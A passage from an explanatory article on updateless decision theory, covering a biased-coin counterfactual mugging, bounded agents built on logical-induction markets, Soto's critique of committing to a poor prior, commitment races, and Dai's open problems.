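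They also try to explain how an agent should treat a bad prior, using a variant of counterfactual mugging. Omega's coin is biased, and at first every bias is equally likely. Before the real toss, Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses. Omega then asks for $10 if the real toss lands heads, and gives the agent $100 on tails if it would have paid on heads. If Omega bases the reward on what the agent would do after seeing those same practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. After eight heads in eight tosses, the chance of another head is 9/10, so it should pay. After ten in ten, the chance is 11/12, so it should refuse. But if Omega considers what the agent would do after every possible series of practice tosses, the agent should pay regardless of which series it saw.

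The best policy thus uses the information only when Omega takes it into account. Demski and colleagues would like an agent with limited computing power to treat the results of its thinking in the same way. It would then behave as if it had updated unless it had a good reason not to, and its poor early beliefs would do less damage.

Demski and colleagues don't know how to build such an agent. Its inputs would have to include its entire state of belief, since thinking changes beliefs without new outside evidence. But a statement that lists all the market's prices is much longer than any statement the market is currently pricing. Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for assigning probabilities to these long statements, so that changes in the market's prices look like ordinary updating. Demski and colleagues conjecture that such rules would let them adapt UDT1 to agents with limited computing power.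 They expect the results to be more realistic than their present ones, but "still woefully unrealistic". An earlier attempt by Demski and Soto produced a version of UDT that the 2025 paper describes as not very good.

### Committing oneself in ignorance

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, accepts that an agent should be updateless if it has a prior and only wants to maximise expected utility by that prior, but he doubts that real agents should have that goal. The world is complicated, especially when it contains other agents, and any prior leaves a great deal out. He thinks an agent would have to fix its prior long before it knew enough to commit itself for ever, so it would probably do worse on average than one that kept learning.

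For example, suppose an agent's early beliefs give a 1% chance that there is a being that will destroy 1,000 units of value unless the agent performs a pointless ritual, which loses 1 unit. The being predicts the agent's policy at the outset and punishes the agent if that policy would ever omit the ritual. Under the early beliefs, omitting the ritual loses 10 units on average, so the policy includes it. If the agent later finds overwhelming evidence that no such being exists, an agent that updates stops performing the ritual, but an updateless agent continues because its policy already covered the case in which it would find that evidence.

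One reply is that the agent is correctly following its prior, so the fault lies in the prior. This is harder to accept when the prior comes from a market that has run for only a few steps, because nobody chose that 1% after careful thought. Diffractor's limit on influence is a more constructive answer because it excludes beings that can make unlimited demands at every decision point. The agent would still need some reason to believe that its environment has such a limit.

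A commenter on Soto's post argued that he had things backwards, and that an agent with a *trapped prior*, one that no evidence can shift, is updating badly. The commenter also argued that commitment races come from treating accurate information about other agents as dangerous, whereas updatelessness is supposed to make information safe to have. This is a good reply if the agent's prior already describes the situation well, because the agent can then learn anything without being tempted away from its policy. It is less convincing for an agent that must commit while its prior is still poor. Soto answered that a prior can include possible surprises, which helps, but that every prior leaves some possibilities out.

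Soto also expects updateless agents to have trouble with one another. Two agents with different priors may choose incompatible policies, such as conflicting demands for a fair share, and neither will revise its demand after meeting the other. He knew of no convincing argument that very intelligent agents would start with beliefs similar enough to prevent this. He thinks real agents are closer to Demski's 2017 model, in which an agent chooses a policy after some learning and relies on it for a while.

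Dai has never claimed that UDT settles such questions, and he has since listed several problems it leaves open. UDT seems to turn disputes about how to reason when you could be any of several observers into differences of preference, but he asks whether that is right and where such preferences would come from. He also finds game theory more confusing under UDT than under causal decision theory. Suppose 95% of a population follow UDT and the rest follow causal decision theory. They meet at random, can't tell who follows which theory, and play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used for the twins. The UDT agents mostly meet each other, so their best policy is to cooperate, which earns them $950,000 on average. The causal agents defect and average $951,000.

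Another item on Dai's list is how humans should reason about the connections between their own decisions and those of others. UDT assumes an agent that has its own source code and receives its input as a string of symbols, which makes these connections at least a well-defined mathematical question, but humans have no such access to themselves.
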